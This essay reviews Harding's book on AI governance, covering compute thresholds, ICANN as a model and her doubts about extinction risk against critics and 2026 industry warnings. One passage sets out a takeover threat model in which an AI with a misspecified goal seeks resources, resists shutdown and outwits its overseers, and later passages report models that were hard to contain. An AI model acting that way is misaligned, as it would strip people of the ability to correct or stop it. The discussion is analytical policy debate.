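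An AI limit as clear as the fourteen-day limit on embryo research would have to measure something inspectors can count that also tracks what people fear. Days met both requirements because embryos develop on a fixed timetable, so a fourteen-day embryo in 2026 is at the same stage as one in 1984.

The obvious candidate is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's AI Act already uses this measure, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Officials can estimate the number of operations from chips, hours and electricity. But as methods improve, developers get more ability out of the same computation, so a model that falls below the line next year may be more capable than one that crossed it last year. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting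 it work for longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total.

The alternative is to measure what a model can do, for example whether it can copy itself to other computers or help a novice make a pathogen. These abilities are much closer to what people fear. But they are also stages of development, and Warnock's committee rejected that kind of criterion as too easy to dispute. Two teams of testers can reach different answers about the same model, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake has a strong incentive to prefer the reassuring one.

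The best available rule probably combines a computation threshold with tests of dangerous abilities, much as the 1990 Act combined the appearance of the primitive streak with a 14-day limit. Officials would examine models above the threshold and use the test results to decide what happens next. The 14-day limit was enough by itself to end research on an embryo, whereas crossing the computation threshold would only lead to testing.

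### The early internet and the loss of trust

Harding's account of the internet starts with public purpose. She describes how young, reforming politicians joined forces with "the business titans of the new Gilded Age", and gives Al Gore a leading part. As a senator, Gore sponsored the High Performance Computing Act of 1991, which put federal money into faster networks and helped pay for the research centre in Illinois where programmers wrote Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular. As vice-president from 1993, he promoted the network's commercial growth. His career is good evidence that politicians shaped the internet, though the Clinton administration decided to leave most of it to business.

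The Clinton administration could not simply leave the internet's address system to the market. Until 1998 Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, oversaw the central records under government contracts, and Network Solutions had a monopoly on registering names ending in .com. Trademark owners, foreign governments and engineers all complained about this arrangement. The administration asked for a private non-profit body to take over, and ICANN was founded in California in September 1998.

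ICANN decides which endings, such as .com or .bank, go into the internet's master list and who runs them. There has to be one list because, with two, the same web address could lead to different sites. ICANN also coordinates the distribution of numerical addresses through regional registries. CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* adds that the timing was lucky because the network was just becoming commercial, the American government wanted to give the job away, and the internet's pioneers had spent years arguing over how to do it.

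Companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part in ICANN's decisions. Harding admires this multistakeholder governance, in which governments sit on an advisory committee and don't have sole control. This model has been less open to ordinary people than it sounds. In 2000 ICANN let internet users around the world elect five of its directors, and about 34,000 people voted. Two years later its board abolished the elections. Someone who wants to take part today has a lot to learn first. In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future of Tech Policy*, Hendrix mentions a wiki that lists close to 200 acronyms in the field.

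Harding's second internet chapter is her counter-example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress widened the government's powers to collect data, and the intelligence agencies used those powers in secret. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed through journalists that the agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls and obtaining users' data from companies including Google, Facebook and Apple. People also learned how much of the internet economy depended on harvesting personal data. As a result, she writes, AI "is being built in an environment of shattered trust".

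Opinion polls fit her claim. In The New York Review of Books, Sue Halpern cites an Ipsos survey in which 83 per cent of Americans did not trust companies to develop AI responsibly. Snowden may have little to do with that figure, since social media scandals and the technology itself are reason enough for distrust. Distrust did not stop people from using the services, but it did have some political effect, as Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015.

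Snowden's disclosures also helped to end American control of ICANN. The Commerce Department had kept a contract that gave it the final say over changes to the master list. The Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025) attributes this partly to ICANN's unstable early years and its lack of accountability. After the disclosures, American control became much harder to defend abroad, and in October 2013 the heads of ICANN and other internet bodies called for ICANN's functions to become more international. The department announced in March 2014 that it would give up its role.

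Domestic opponents argued that the United States should keep its oversight role to shield the internet from China, Russia and Iran. According to Georgia Tech, the Obama administration needed two years to overcome them, partly by presenting an independent ICANN as a defence against governments that wanted more control. American oversight ended on 1 October 2016.

### ICANN as a model for AI

Harding's claim for ICANN is fairly modest. As Halpern reports it, a community-run body might at least work out "the kinds of rules of the road" that AI should follow. Halpern's account adds that private companies own the AI and that the body would lack a government's means of enforcement, but it does not make clear whether these caveats are Halpern's own or Harding's. Harding herself admits that compromise, humility and the acceptance that one might be wrong are scarce in the technology industry, and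 a body that works by consensus needs all of them.

Aylett objects that ICANN regulates addresses but not what people do with them, which is "a much bigger can of worms". Chesterman similarly calls its disputes "exceptionally narrow and easily defined". Harding's chronology strengthens their case. ICANN did its job throughout the years when, she says, governments and companies destroyed public trust in the internet, but it could not have stopped them because surveillance was outside its remit.

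After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains, such as .ru, and ICANN refused. The Tony Blair Institute's *Revitalising Global Internet Governance* explains that the internet's governing bodies put keeping the network unified ahead of their support for Ukraine. That was sensible for an organisation that manages internet addresses, but a body responsible for dangerous AI would have to cut people off because of what they were doing.

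ICANN has no police powers, but it can enforce its rules through contracts. A company that breaks its contract can lose the right to run a domain ending such as .com or to sell names under it. This works because everyone wants to be on the one list that all computers use. AI developers don't depend on such a list, so they can release a model for customers to use without asking anyone's permission.

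Halpern is also right to stress who owns AI. In 1998 businesses wanted someone to settle the rules for names because they needed those rules to trade online. By contrast, she reports that technology companies spent more than €100 million in one year lobbying to make the EU's AI rules voluntary, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, threatened to leave Europe over a draft of them (he stayed). Such companies would probably attend an international forum that had no power over them, but do little more.

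ICANN would be a better model for the parts of AI that resemble an address system. For example, if millions of AI agents are to deal with each other online, someone may have to run a common register showing who is responsible for each one. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, and being excluded would harm them.

Halpern favours a proposal from the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, who wants AI engineers to qualify and hold licences as doctors do, and to face malpractice suits if they fall short. Halpern likes that it needs no new government bureaucracy, but a compulsory licence needs a law and someone with the power to revoke it. Britain gave the HFEA that power over fertility clinics in 1990, which makes Harding's IVF chapter a better guide to Sharma's idea than her chapters on the internet.

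## Harding's doubts about extinction risk, and the replies

Harding doesn't think advanced AI will kill all humans. She said so most bluntly in *Beware the Squirrel* (Harding, 2023), a guest essay for the political newsletter Comment is Freed, published ten months before the book. Nobody could correct a mistake about extinction risk afterwards, whereas Britain can revisit its embryo law and the United States could give up its control of ICANN when that control became an embarrassment. AI safety researchers have barely discussed the book, so most of the replies to her arguments come from people who were answering other sceptics.

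### What Harding denies and what she fears

In the essay, Harding goes "out on a limb" and predicts that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, will not cause human extinction. She had seen an earlier wave of alarm between 2015 and 2017, partly from inside DeepMind, which she joined in 2016, when commentators wrote repeatedly about a machine that destroys the world to make paperclips. She thought the "fearmongers" had since retreated to the fringe, until ChatGPT brought them back.

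Harding argues that nobody has clearly explained how AI could kill everyone "really, in the physical world", that there is little or no evidence that it could, and that numerous AI experts reject the idea. She also thinks the idea does harm, because funders who believe it have less to spend on helping people whom AI is hurting now. She expects critics to reply that even a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction would justify doing everything possible to prevent it. She accepts that researchers may work on the risk if it is their passion, but she doesn't want funders to put it first.

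Harding does think AI is dangerous, and expects it to stay so over the next decade. She worries that people will use it for jobs it can't do, where a human should decide, or in ways that break the social contract between a democratic government and its citizens. In her summary of the book, she says she is happy for AI to recommend a television programme but nervous about an AI doctor or lawyer. In the book she also describes what automation does to workers. Scialom, reviewing it on Nordot, picks out an Amazon manager's remark that "you're sort of like a robot but in human form".

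The flat prediction about extinction comes from the essay. The book's best-known claim is that the atomic bomb is a poor analogy for AI, and a reader could accept that and still believe AI might kill everyone.

### The atomic bomb comparison

Harding rejects the comparison with the bomb mainly because of its effect on politics. In her interview with Khalili, she says that metaphors of war feel clarifying but restrict people's thinking, and she believes governments that see AI as a lethal weapon will stop looking for ways to cooperate on it. The bomb also came out of a secret military project, the opposite of the public involvement she wants. *Democracy, A.I., Election, Oh My!*, a newsletter about a podcast on which she was a guest, describes her message as a plea not to "cede the future to a narrow way of being and thinking".

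Some people who study weapons support her view. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that tens of firms and countries are developing AI, which makes its spread much harder to limit. It recommends that policymakers study fields such as outer space, which Harding also studied.

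But the nuclear age produced cooperation as well as an arms race. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union formed a "tacit partnership" in the 1960s to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that had tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology, the others agreed not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provided safeguards. The treaty is arguably a better example of rivals cooperating than the Outer Space Treaty, because it came with inspectors.

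People also compare AI to nuclear weapons to argue for Harding's own conclusions. The Scientific American opinion article *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* says that the United States "fired the starting gun" of the nuclear arms race and calls for working with adversaries this time. William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, even praises Harding's book for its parallels with earlier breakthroughs "from nuclear weapons to human embryology" in an endorsement printed by Princeton University Press. Harding seems to object specifically to using the comparison to present AI as a weapon that one side must get first.

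*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), offers a compromise by comparing AI to nuclear winter, the slow collapse of the climate after a nuclear war, rather than to the explosions. This would suit Harding, since the harms she fears are also gradual.

### How AI could kill everyone, and how likely it is

On 30 May 2023, thirteen days after Harding's essay, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. Their support showed that the fear extended beyond the fringe. But the statement gave no mechanism by which AI could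 cause extinction, so it didn't answer Harding's question.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out two answers. The first is that AI could help people do something terrible, such as make a pathogen. The second is that AI itself could get out of control, in roughly these steps:

1. Developers can't specify exactly what they want, so a system ends up with a goal slightly different from theirs.
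2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so the system seeks resources and resists shutdown.
3. The system improves its own abilities, or helps to build more capable successors, until it can outwit the people who try to stop it.

Sceptics reply that people would notice and turn the computers off, as Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested in 2016. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligent system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people and acquire resources without human help. But this follows largely from the definition, since a system that is better than people at nearly everything will also be better at getting round them. The hard question is whether anyone can build one.

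The first answer meets Harding's demand for a physical explanation much better. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. In The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, Bengio says he lost sleep over an engineered "super-coronavirus". Harding's essay is about superintelligent and out-of-control systems, and it barely discusses misuse by people. Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, thinks this is a common mistake. He argues that the basic danger is the power advanced AI would give whoever has it, and that many people dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible.

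Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have since described one extinction scenario at book length and called for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. Harding can no longer say that nobody has tried to explain how extinction would happen, though she can still argue that describing a scenario does little to show how likely it is.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. A comment on the website of The Studies Show, a science podcast, quotes a forecasting tournament with results published in 2023. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3.9 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent, and the two groups barely converged. In a separate survey, machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for outcomes such as extinction. In the first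 International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, Bengio and dozens of other experts described a similar spread of opinion on loss of control, from implausible to likely.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that these percentages only look scientific. Nobody can observe how often humanity goes extinct, so the figures are personal judgments about something unprecedented. That is right, and nobody should rely on the difference between 3.9 and 5 per cent. But the objection applies equally to Harding's certainty. Even the sceptical forecasters' figure is 38 times the 0.01 per cent that she was prepared to dismiss.

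*Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a Nature editorial against "AI doomsday" talk, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Harding can't justify ignoring the risk of extinction just by pointing to a lack of proof, or to some experts' disbelief when other experts of equal standing disagree.

### Attention and money

Harding's claim about distraction doesn't depend on the odds of extinction being zero. When critics say that concern for the future needn't come at the expense of the present, she replies that it is a zero-sum game ("Well, actually, it is"). Clegg, her former boss, has made a similar argument.

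Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They admit that some trade-offs are real, since work to remove bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.)

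The best experimental study of the question measures public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, surveyed 10,800 people in 2024, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Across three experiments, some participants read five news headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

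The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. This effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

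*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far. Hoes and Gilardi show that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about bias or lost jobs, but Harding's complaint was about what foundations and governments pay for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, also notes that the result does not settle the question of funding or institutional agendas.

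The figures on funding are patchy. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms, though they set no timetable. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. So funding for work on present harms grew in the same year that extinction became a respectable worry.

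None of this shows what funders would have done otherwise. Open Philanthropy also pays for work on malaria and pandemics, and without its interest in extinction it might well have spent the $336 million on those instead of on algorithmic bias. Harding's argument works better for public money, since a minister with one budget for AI research has to choose. Loi and colleagues mention the Alignment Project, a fund supported by British and Canadian government institutes for research on controlling future AI systems. But Harding observes that companies give their ethics and safety teams a fraction of what they spend on building AI. If so, ethics and safety researchers would gain more from seeking a share of that larger budget than from competing with each other.

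Loi and colleagues make a stronger case than Harding for a conflict between preventing extinction and addressing present injustice. They argue that people who multiply a tiny chance of extinction by countless future generations will always get a number that outweighs any present injustice. Companies can accept this reasoning, they add, because preventing a distant catastrophe doesn't threaten this year's profits. The first point is a good objection to one school of philosophy, but the case for taking extinction seriously doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

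Present harms may also make a later disaster more likely. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights abuses could erode democracy until countries can no longer work together against a serious threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes much the same argument from the perspective of people worried about extinction. If they are right, some of the work Harding wants to protect would also reduce the extinction risk she dismisses.

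Harding has a stronger case when she asks people who spread alarm whether they are helping. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want more public pressure for AI rules, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They conclude that talk of extinction has not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

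### The warnings of 2026

As late as March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had moved on and was using AI to plan children's birthday parties. Then, on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In August, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 471* (2026) that a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face had made him much more worried about humans losing a conflict with machines.

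Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that people in the industry legitimately fear that superhuman systems "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Queally 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he proposed outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause. Axios reported on 24 November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely ("Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release"). The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests.

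This is serious evidence of danger, and it supports one step in the argument for extinction risk, because the theory predicts models that their own developers struggle to contain. But a model can be too dangerous to release because it would help criminals shut down hospitals, which would be dreadful but far less severe than everyone dying. Harding allowed for dangers of that kind in her essay. Coxon did talk about everyone dying, but his resignation shows how afraid he was and doesn't supply the mechanism she asked for.

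Harding can explain such warnings by self-interest, since she thinks the laboratories gain from looking indispensable. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had similarly called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Self-interest might explain a chief executive's motives, but not why a researcher would give up his job. Citizens can act without settling the question of motive. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that when companies warn of existential risks from their own products, the public should demand more than promises of economic growth.

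Harding spoke to Khalili in early June, before most of these warnings. When he asked where the current path leads, she predicted excessive government control, less safe systems and "vassal states" that must pick a superpower. She didn't list extinction, and she neither repeated nor withdrew her 2023 prediction. Mainstream opinion has moved in the meantime. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, applies Harding's method to a danger she doesn't believe in. It urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI, with the United States and China on board.

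### The treaty and the fear behind it

Harding's own first case, the Outer Space Treaty, suggests that governments should act on extreme risks. She presents it as a triumph of cooperation at a time when the threat of nuclear war was "all too real". That threat was part of the reason for the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers. They banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put one there. If they had waited for evidence of harm from orbital weapons, there would have been no treaty. The fourteen-day rule was also precautionary.

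Harding's best reply is that the negotiators of the 1960s knew what they were afraid of. According to the New York Times essay, physicists realised within months of discovering nuclear fission that it could make a bomb, and by 1963 the world had seen what such a bomb did to a city. AI researchers, by contrast, disagree about the danger. Bengio loses sleep over it, while his frequent collaborator Yann LeCun finds talk of existential risk ridiculous. The negotiators could also state exactly what they were banning. A government that fears superintelligence in general has nothing so specific to ban, and may instead decide that it should build superintelligence first.

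This reply is good, but it supports less than the essay claims. It gives governments a reason to look for specific rules, but doesn't show that extinction won't happen. The founders of nuclear governance acted despite uncertainty. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that the future of nuclear energy looked as unclear to them as AI's does now, and that several of them doubted they could prevent the bomb from spreading at all. Some 2026 proposals are also quite specific. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and a government could require that without first deciding whether Harding or Bengio is right.
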